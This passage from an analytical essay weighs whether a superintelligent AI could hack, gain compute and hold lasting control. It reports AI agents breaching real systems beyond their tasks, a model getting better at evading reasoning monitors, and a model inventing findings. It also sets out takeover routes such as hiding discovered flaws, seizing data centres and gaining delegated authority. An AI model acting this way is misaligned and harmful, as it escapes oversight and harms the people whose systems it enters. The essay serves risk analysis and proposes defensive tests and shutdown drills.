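The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests AI models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that experts build for the models to attack. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models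 have solved the hardest of these ranges in every run they completed.

Designers planted a weakness in the earlier ranges for the models to find. Zero Energy has no planted weakness and follows many of the practices that security experts recommend. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, with help from a specialist security firm.

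| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to Constantin, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

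The low cost matters for the condition about breadth because, at $168 per attempt, a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 attempts. That is far more than an attacker could make if every network required a skilled team.

However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that nobody was defending Zero Energy while the models attacked it, and that a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so members of the public could not have got the same results from it. The safeguards matter for preventing crime but not for this question, because an AI trying to overcome humanity would not refuse to hack. The lack of defenders matters a great deal. AISI said its earlier ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, did not penalize a model for setting off alerts, and began with the attacker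 already inside the network. Tests like these measure whether a model can get through a network, but provide almost no evidence about whether it could stay there unnoticed.

Results on real products are less one-sided. The security company Irregular tests whether models can find unknown flaws in software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difficulty labels are evidently rough, since both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. But neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite", so there are still tasks of this kind that GPT-6 Astra can't do.

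The companies' own assessments also show a sharp rise in ability. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as the first model to meet the standard. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its protections. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), also places both models at the Critical level.

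Anthropic's tests support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, calls their cyber capabilities the strongest of any model the company had released. Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own behaviour from "very low" to "low", because of recent incidents during cybersecurity tests. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the company's November upgrade, which is again a single model that the public can use with strong cyber safeguards and that approved organizations can use with fewer.

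AISI has also tried to measure the pace of progress by tracking the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, managed tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, though AISI says such figures are too low because it limited how much text each model could produce. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimate of how long this task length takes to double fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that two models released that spring then beat the faster trend by a wide margin. AISI said it was unclear whether they were exceptions or the start of an even faster trend.

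### Attacks on real systems

In November 2025 Anthropic reported what it called the first large espionage campaign carried out mostly by an AI. A group it believed was working for the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organizations worldwide and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented findings, so the operators had to check its claims. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for others to verify its account.

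The campaign was small compared with a takeover, and it didn't stay secret. Anthropic noticed it in mid-September, investigated for ten days and closed the accounts. The hackers relied on a model that ran on someone else's computers, where its owner could monitor it. A superintelligent AI would usually start in the same position, so it would have to hide from its developer as well as from the organizations it attacked. Hiding from the developer may be getting easier. OpenAI found that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz finds this alarming, but thinks that for now, monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions could catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

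In 2026 models began breaking into real systems without anyone asking them to. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into real systems that summer during security tests, mostly by basic means. In one case, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it then paused certain training for two weeks to strengthen its security. AISI also had an incident, in which agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened controls on internet access before resuming most of its work.

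An OpenAI agent also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

These accidents are good evidence that many systems are easy to enter, since the models got in without exceptional skill. They are also some evidence about secrecy, because three months could be a long time in a contest with a fast-thinking AI. But the Australian government's ignorance doesn't show that the agent hid well, or even that it tried to. None of the reported incidents gave a model lasting control of anything important.

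### Flaws found and flaws fixed in 2026

If AI made computers much easier to attack, the effects should have started to appear in 2026, when both attackers and defenders got far better models. "Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025" (Clubic, November 2026) reports that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

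If attackers exploited 1.4% of fewer than 50,000 flaws in 2025, they exploited fewer than 700. The same share of more than 100,000 is over 1,400, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled even though the percentage has held steady. Exploited flaws are still a tiny fraction of the total, and counting them doesn't measure how much damage each one did, because a flaw that attackers used once counts the same as one they used against a million computers.

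Attacks seem to have risen later than discoveries. On 3 November, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in known flaws. Three weeks later, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had observed a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the tools gave attackers no abilities beyond those a typical attacker could already get. But the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, which is how an AI would breach many systems.

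Defenders have also been fixing security flaws in large numbers. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security ("Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws", October 2026). The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed over a thousand in a month.

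But not everyone can keep up like that. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives its strongest cyber models to selected defenders and publishes a ledger of the flaws they find. Infosecurity Magazine (November 2026), in "Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes", describes a critical review by VulnCheck that counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4%. Some of the rest are presumably minor, and many reports were probably recent, so the proportion should rise. Still, AI has sped up finding flaws more than fixing them.

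The year's most worrying case involved PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. On 21 October, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to "PHP rushes out emergency patches..." (The Next Web, October 2026). "PHP2Shell postmortem" (TechTarget, December 2026) describes how word leaked early and how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Many people feared that attackers with AI would act before website owners could install the fixes. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to "PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive" (SC Media UK, October 2026).

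People who expect defenders to cope can fairly claim this as a success, because defenders found the flaws first and endangered organizations took drastic precautions within days. But that success depended on the finders reporting the flaws. An AI that meant to use them would have kept them secret, and the websites' owners would have been safe only if someone else had discovered the same flaws in time.

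### Who gains more from the same models?

Attackers and defenders each have advantages. People often say that attacking is easier because attackers need to find only one way in, while defenders have to block every way. But defenders can inspect their own software before anyone else sees it, watch what happens on their networks and protect millions of users with one fix. They can also disconnect a system completely, although they may lose a lot by doing so.

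A simple model shows how these advantages compare. Suppose that a program contains *N* flaws that an attacker could use. The attacker finds each one with probability *a*, and defenders find and fix each one beforehand with probability *d*. If these probabilities are independent, the chance that the attacker has at least one working flaw is

1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))^*N*.

With 100 flaws, the results are:

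| Share that defenders fix first | Attacker finds 10% | Attacker finds 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 60% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 9% |

Fixing software flaws helps defenders very little until they have fixed nearly all of them, at which point it helps enormously. Defenders might therefore end up much safer than they are today if their software has few flaws or they can repair it quickly, but they might gain almost nothing if they fix only part of the backlog.

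The result also depends on whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws, since that affects how long an AI could rely on its secret discoveries. In 2017 researchers at the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 flaws that their finders had kept secret. These lasted nearly seven years on average, and outsiders discovered only about 6% of them a year. Secret flaws should last a much shorter time now, because thousands of defenders search the same code with the same few models, and copies of one model probably notice similar things, unless the attacker has a model that nobody else can use.

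Barak and Edelman expect AI to become better than people at hacking, but they don't think this favours an AI that wants to take over, because they see hacking as engineering work that AIs without long-term plans could do just as well. There are already many examples of AI doing this work for defenders. OpenAI trained GPT‑6 Cyber to find flaws and develop fixes. In a two-week exercise, AISI used some of the best models to look for mistakes in the setup of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones.

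Barak and Edelman also hope that people with AI tools could vastly expand the use of formally verified software. Programmers state exactly what such software must and must not do, then prove mathematically that the code always complies, with a computer checking every step of the proof. Where this works, it rules out whole classes of flaws, so defenders no longer have to find them one at a time. Barak and Edelman add that this work would protect people from human criminals, so it would be worth doing even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

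Until recently, this seemed hopeless for most software because it took so much work. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, reported in 2009 that it took them about 20 person-years to verify 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, the more than 40 million lines of the Linux kernel would take about 90,000 person-years. But AI has become very good at writing proofs that computers can check. Anthropic says that its newest model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, whereas a team of mathematicians had started that job in 2024 with five years of funding. If AI reduces the work of verifying software even roughly as much, Barak and Edelman's hope looks considerably more realistic than it did in 2022.

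But a proof guarantees only what its authors thought to specify. It also relies on the hardware behaving as they assumed, and it can't stop an employee from giving a password to the wrong person. The more serious problem is that somebody has to replace the software people use now.

Security officials are pessimistic mainly because organizations are slow to replace vulnerable technology. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack hit more than 200,000 computers through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Some old industrial equipment can't accept updates at all, and its owners may be reluctant to shut down a plant to replace it. In *Cyber chief*, Martin reports that the head of the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed and expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The NCSC head thinks the danger comes from weaknesses that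 people have tolerated for too long, not from new methods of attack invented by AI.

Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argues that defenders also can't use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin reports that Chismon started from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' are political. An attacker can let an AI try anything and accept whatever damage it causes. A hospital that let an AI change its systems without supervision might harm patients, so somebody has to approve each change. AI companies' safeguards can also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the best models have often refused defenders' requests, which is partly why OpenAI offers approved defenders a more permissive version.

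Most of this debate concerns human attackers, who generally have worse models than the best-equipped defenders. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a Chinese open-weight model, whose weights appeared in November, matches Anthropic's June model on three test networks. In July AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes this gap as time for defenders with the strongest closed models to act before everyone gets the same abilities.

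A superintelligent AI would reverse that advantage, because it would be the most capable model in the world and defenders would be using older ones. Even a short lead can matter a great deal. GPT-6 Astra solved the network every time, while GPT-5.6 Sol, one generation older, failed every time. Zero Energy's defences might have been better if OpenAI had built them with GPT-5.6 Sol's help, but nobody has shown that they would have held. The AI's lead would be larger if a company had kept it secret while it improved.

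Defenders might also be relying on copies of the hostile AI. If it were the best available tool for finding flaws, companies would want it to inspect their most important software, and it could leave some flaws out of its reports. The strongest protection is to have AIs from different developers inspect the same code, and to check proofs of the code's correctness with a simple program that people can understand. Both measures are feasible, but a company with thousands of unfixed flaws may not think it has time for them.

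AI models are already very good at finding flaws and using them to enter unmonitored networks, and they are improving extremely fast. A superintelligence could therefore quite likely gain access to many ordinary systems. There is far less evidence that it could stay in many important ones for months while alert people with good AI tools looked for it.

### Putting defenders in the test

A better test would use copies of real company and government networks, defended by security staff who have AI tools and are free to disconnect machines or change the rules. The attacking model would have to keep its access for several months and produce an effect the testers chose beforehand, and each alert would count against it. The testers would record how many networks it held at once, how long it went unnoticed, and whether it achieved the effect before the staff removed it.

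They should also vary the age of the defenders' models, for example by having the newest model attack networks whose staff use models from three, six or twelve months earlier. The key measure is how far behind the defenders can be and still stop half of the attacks. If that gap shrank with each generation until even slightly older models were useless, a secret lead of a few months might be enough for an AI to breach almost anything. If defenders with year-old models kept removing intruders within days, even as the attackers improved, the premise would look weak.

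Formally verified systems need a separate test, since they may be the only ones a defender could keep secure however far ahead the attacker is. A government could let each new model attack one for months and offer a large prize to any developer whose model got in. If several generations of models failed, that would suggest that people can secure some computers against an AI. The remaining dispute would be about how many of the important computers people had rebuilt that way.

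## Whether access could become control of physical force and compute

An AI that had persuaded many people and broken into many networks would still be a program running on machines that other people power and repair. The fifth premise of the argument set out earlier is that it could turn this access into lasting control. Both sides tend to give this premise little scrutiny. People who expect the AI to win often treat it as a detail that a superintelligence would work out, and people who expect it to lose often say that somebody would shut the AI off.

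Access to a system can fall far short of control over it. Hackers spent months inside the networks of Ukraine's electricity companies, but the blackout they caused lasted only about six hours.

### What AI needs from people

An AI's most urgent need is electricity, and power-station staff, fuel suppliers and repair crews keep it flowing. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's electricity use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 as 1.9 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors.

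An AI could go longer without new chips than without electricity, but new chips are much harder to replace. TSMC, a Taiwanese company with more than 80,000 employees, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. It relies on printing machines with about 100,000 parts each, which only the Dutch company ASML knows how to build. Much of the skill involved is probably the kind Grace describes, which people learn from each other and never write down.

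Existing chips wear out slowly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though people disagree about how many. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 220 faults in chips or their memory in 54 days. If every fault had been permanent, about 9% of the chips would have failed in a year. At that rate, a data centre that never replaced any chips would still have about half of them working after seven years.

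| What an AI needs | Who supplies it now | Roughly how long it could do without |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Power companies and fuel suppliers | Minutes on batteries, days on generators |
| Cooling and repairs | Data-centre staff and contractors | Weeks or months, with growing losses |
| New chips | Factories, mostly in Taiwan | Years |

Blake Richards and three other AI researchers argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it would need people as much as people need plants that make oxygen. That would be a reason for it not to kill everybody, but a much weaker reason for it not to take over, because a ruler can depend on people and still rule them, as every dictator does with the people who provide food, electricity and soldiers.

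People can bring down a ruler if enough of them refuse to cooperate at once. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that 53% of major nonviolent resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. The nonviolent campaigns often won because soldiers and police stopped obeying orders. An AI that ruled through human soldiers would face the same danger unless it had enough robots to replace them.

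### What robots can do

Factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots at the end of 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most repeat a few movements in a space that people have arranged for them, and people install and repair them.

Humanoid robots, which their makers hope will do a wider range of jobs, were still rare at the start of 2026. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 in 2025. One of the longest factory trials ended that year at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where the company Figure said its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding over about 11 months. The robots did useful work, but they did only one job, and nobody was trying to stop them.

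Even if companies shipped ten times as many in 2026, that would be 130,000 humanoids, compared with about 3.6 billion human workers. From there, yearly output would take almost ten years to reach 100 million if it doubled every year, and just under three if it grew tenfold every year. A superintelligence might speed this up, but only through factories that people own and work in.

At first, better software could make more difference than better factories. A person operating a humanoid robot by remote control can make it do many chores it can't do alone, so the hardware is already more capable than the software. A superintelligence could presumably get much more work out of existing robots, but it couldn't make a few hundred thousand of them do the work of billions of people.

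Remote-controlled weapons are more common than humanoid robots. Ukraine made about two million drones in 2024, and drones have caused most of the recent casualties in its war with Russia. An AI that directed a fleet like that would control considerable physical force. But people build, charge, arm and launch the drones, and an army that had lost control of them would presumably stop launching more. So for now, an AI could keep physical power for long only if people worked for it, knowingly or not.

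### The RAND study

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2025 by the American research organization RAND, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examined what an AI would need to cause human extinction. They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute this by considering nuclear war, disease and deliberate interference with the climate.

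They asked whether an AI could kill everybody, which is far harder than killing a great many people, because humans are numerous, adaptable and live all over the planet. They concluded that an AI would need to aim at extinction, control the physical systems that create the danger, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep itself running after there was nobody left to maintain it.

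The researchers did not rule out extinction. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), they judged that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could cause considerable devastation if somebody programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes pandemics and nuclear war as more tangible concerns than AI doom.

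Defenders of Yudkowsky's view can object that the researchers considered only dangers that people can already describe, and that a superintelligence might think of others. This objection is weaker against the four requirements, which apply to any plan. The AI would still need some way to act on the physical world and some way to keep running afterwards.

The bigger difficulty is that extinction and takeover are different goals. An AI that took over could make people maintain it and run the power stations, but it would have to keep them obedient, perhaps for decades. RAND's findings therefore count strongly against a quick extermination by an AI that depends on people, but only weakly against a takeover that leaves most people alive and at work.

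### One developer's share of the world's compute

Unlike robots, chips are plentiful, and an AI can use them directly. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Assuming chips take three months to install, about 16 million of those were probably running, or 12 million if installation takes six months. Another Epoch AI analysis, *Largest AI Data Center*, puts world capacity at 20.2 million at the end of March 2026. The total must be much higher by now, since Epoch AI finds that the capacity companies add each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

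Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing hardware at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and mostly rent it from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A model that turned against either developer would therefore also have to deal with the cloud companies that own the hardware.

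| Developer | Compute used at end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents (90% range) | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 4% |

Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates their holdings mainly from their electricity capacity and spending, with some guesswork. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain, because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their hardware between frontier AI and everything else.

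If a hostile AI gained control of all the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, it would have about 11% of the world's running AI compute, and everyone else would have 8.2 times as much. Given the uncertainty in both figures, that multiple might be anything from 4.5 to 12.

What the rest of the world could do with that hardware depends on how good its models were. Part of the 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of a given level of AI performance comes from chips, which Epoch AI says have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. That leaves roughly a tenfold annual gain from better models and software. If the hostile AI were *t* years ahead in those, its opponents would need 10^*t* times as much compute to do the same work. Having *R* times the AI's hardware would therefore make up for a lead of

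*t* = log₁₀ *R* years.

| Hardware on the human side | Multiple of the AI's | Lead it would make up for |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 8.2 | 11 months |
| The other four developers' compute | 2.5 | 5 months |
| A quarter of everything else | 2.0 | 4 months |

The lower rows are more realistic because much of the world's AI compute is used to choose advertisements and videos or to serve other customers, and its owners couldn't quickly switch all of it to defence. They would also need models they could trust to run on it. The calculation further favours humanity by assuming that an older model with enough compute can do anything a newer one can. The Zero Energy results give reason to doubt this.

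An AI that controlled OpenAI's computing power could also eliminate most of humanity's advantage in compute by taking over Google's. Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. With both companies' compute, the AI would have 36% of the total. Everyone else would have only 1.8 times as much as the AI, enough to make up for a three-month lead on its part. The difficult part would be keeping control of Google's machines, because its staff could still disconnect them.

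Concentrated ownership of data centers makes it easier for people to cut an AI off, because only a handful of companies would have to agree. The US government also has authority over most of the largest sites. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that China has only three of the top 60.

Humanity's advantage in compute would grow as long as people controlled the chip factories and knew which buyers to refuse. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it tripled again within a year and the hostile AI gained none of the new compute, the AI's share would fall from 11% to less than 4%.

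If nobody suspected the AI and its developer kept expanding, the AI would gain access to more compute. Epoch AI imagines two leading companies that together start with a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share would reach about 80% within five years. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and growth on that scale would require enormous changes in the economy. But it shows how an AI could come to run on most of the world's chips without seizing any.

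### Chances to stop it

Many sceptics expect people to get several chances to stop a dangerous AI. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument and assemble it from the work of several writers. The psychologist Steven Pinker says that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. Richards and his co-authors say that an AI could replace people only in a fully automated economy, which is still far off, and that it could do great physical harm only with access to the right infrastructure.

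In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He thought they would then turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, although he was mainly worried about people misusing it.

Swoboda and colleagues list five checkpoints. People can decide whether to build a superintelligence, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the whole economy, whether to let it have weapons of mass destruction, and whether to shut it down. According to this argument, people can prevent the disaster because they can intervene at each checkpoint.

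Swoboda and colleagues are unconvinced by the last four checkpoints, which come after the superintelligence exists. They expect something so capable to find its own ways to get resources and access, and to prepare for any shutdown attempt. Society might also depend on it so heavily that turning it off would cause widespread disruption. They find the first checkpoint more promising but doubt that people would recognize the danger beforehand or agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems in 2023, no leading developer joined in.

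The first checkpoint is irrelevant to whether a superintelligence that already exists could win. On the others, Swoboda and colleagues move too quickly from what the AI would be good at to what it could obtain, because even the best planner can succeed only if a workable plan exists.

Their point about disruption is stronger. OpenAI's products have around a billion users, and a government that switched them off because of a suspicion would have to justify the disruption. Still, governments have acted over lesser concerns. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about a month in 2023 after the country's privacy regulator objected to its handling of personal data, though ChatGPT was only a few months old then, so few Italian businesses depended on it.

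Several checkpoints are better than one, but much less so if they tend to fail together. If people had a 50% chance of stopping the AI at each of the last four, independently, it would have a 6% chance of getting past them all. Suppose instead that people are equally likely to be alert, and stop it 90% of the time at each checkpoint, or complacent, and stop it only 10% of the time. The average chance of stopping it at each checkpoint is still 50%, but the AI's chance of getting past all four rises to 33%. A government that trusted the AI too much would probably fail at every checkpoint for the same reason.

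### Whether people would act on warnings

In Cold Takes, Karnofsky guesses that people would see some warning signs of an AI takeover but doubts that they could stop it in time. He compares it to civil wars and revolutions, which also have warning signs, but where people start fighting quite suddenly once they see an opportunity to coordinate and win.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 why such outbreaks are so hard to foresee. In his example, one person in a crowd of 100 will riot regardless, another will riot once one person has started, another once two have, and so on. All 100 end up rioting. But if the second person waits for two others instead of one, only the first person riots. An observer who was wrong about only that second person would therefore predict the wrong outcome.

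The comparison with revolutions fits a population of AIs with different goals better than a single agent. Copies that already shared a goal might act even more suddenly, because they wouldn't need to see others move first. But revolutionaries can keep their opinions to themselves, while a developer can read its model's messages and test it as often as it likes. Revolutionaries also have bodies and already live in the places they want to take over. An AI would need to do much more physical preparation, and land, machinery and gigawatts of electricity are hard to hide.

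Large data centres are hard to hide, but an outsider couldn't easily tell at present whether control of some of the world's AI computing capacity had changed. Epoch AI's public list of large data centres accounted for only 26% of that capacity in March 2026. The owners know where the rest is, and governments could find out. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a new site that looks suspiciously large may soon look ordinary.

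People could also see the signs and fail to understand them. In her 1962 study of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter found that American officials had plenty of evidence that Japan was about to attack, but couldn't distinguish it from the misleading evidence around it. Frequent minor misbehaviour by AI systems could have the same effect. After the break-ins by AI models in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and the AI Security Institute paused some of their work and then carried on. That was a reasonable response to accidents that did little lasting harm, but people who have dealt with dozens of such accidents may treat a serious attempt as just another accident.

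### Authority that people hand over

An AI wouldn't need to hide from people who had chosen to put it in charge. In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should make that choice. Axios reported that month in "Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will" that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

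Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to "Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI" (Newsweek, November 2026). He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

All these companies sell AI that makes decisions for people, and they compete with one another, so their leaders' statements are weak evidence of how much authority customers will give up. Amodei's distinction is clear enough at the extremes, but in between, many small tasks can add up to something like government. For example, an AI that drives every lorry supplying a city has some power over that city, even though each journey is only a task.

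Voluntary delegation would make the rest of a takeover much easier. In the earlier example of secret recruitment, an AI that needed three particular people had about a 5% chance of recruiting them all before anyone reported it. If their employer had already given two of the three jobs to the AI, it would need to recruit only one person, and its chance would be 36%. If it had all three jobs, it wouldn't need to manipulate anyone. It also wouldn't need to hack any system it had already been given control of.

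Delegation would also give an AI the authority to make people work together, which Patel says intelligence can't give it. Engineers and soldiers would follow its instructions because that would be their job.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to make an AI prove itself on small decisions first. This is a sensible way to guard against an incompetent AI, but it does much less to guard against one that is waiting for a better opportunity, because that AI would have good reason to do the small jobs well.

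Giving an AI authority is not a takeover as long as people can take the authority back, but a temporary grant of power can become permanent. In March 1933 the German parliament, under heavy intimidation, passed a law that let Hitler's government make laws on its own for four years. When the law was due to expire, nobody in Germany could block its renewal.

Governments seem to be more careful with the most dangerous weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, the presidents of the United States and China, agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement doesn't cover power grids, factories or conventional weapons. Delegating control of these to AI saves money, and an army that refuses to delegate may fear losing to one that does. Delegation is probably the most plausible way for a single AI to gain lasting control of physical force, because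 people would keep doing the physical work.

### Practising a shutdown

Companies could measure how much AI still depends on people by having AI and robots run a data centre and its power plant for a year, while human engineers wait outside and record each time they have to go in. If the engineers still had to go in every week after several generations of robots, an AI would clearly need human workers to keep running. If they stayed out all year, the next test would be whether the robots could also make their own spare parts, which is much harder.

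Governments could hold shutdown drills to test whether people still controlled the compute. Once a year, with little notice, an AI company and its cloud providers would take the company's best model out of service everywhere for a day. Inspectors would record how long this took, whether they could account for every copy, and what stopped working. Grid operators already hold similar drills to rehearse restarting the electricity supply after a total blackout.

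The trend over several years would matter more than any single drill. If each shutdown took minutes and other companies' models took over the work, people could still act on a warning, and premise 5 would look doubtful for any AI they suspected. The premise would look much stronger if the drills grew slower and more expensive every year, or if governments began to cancel them because hospitals and armies could no longer go a day without the model.
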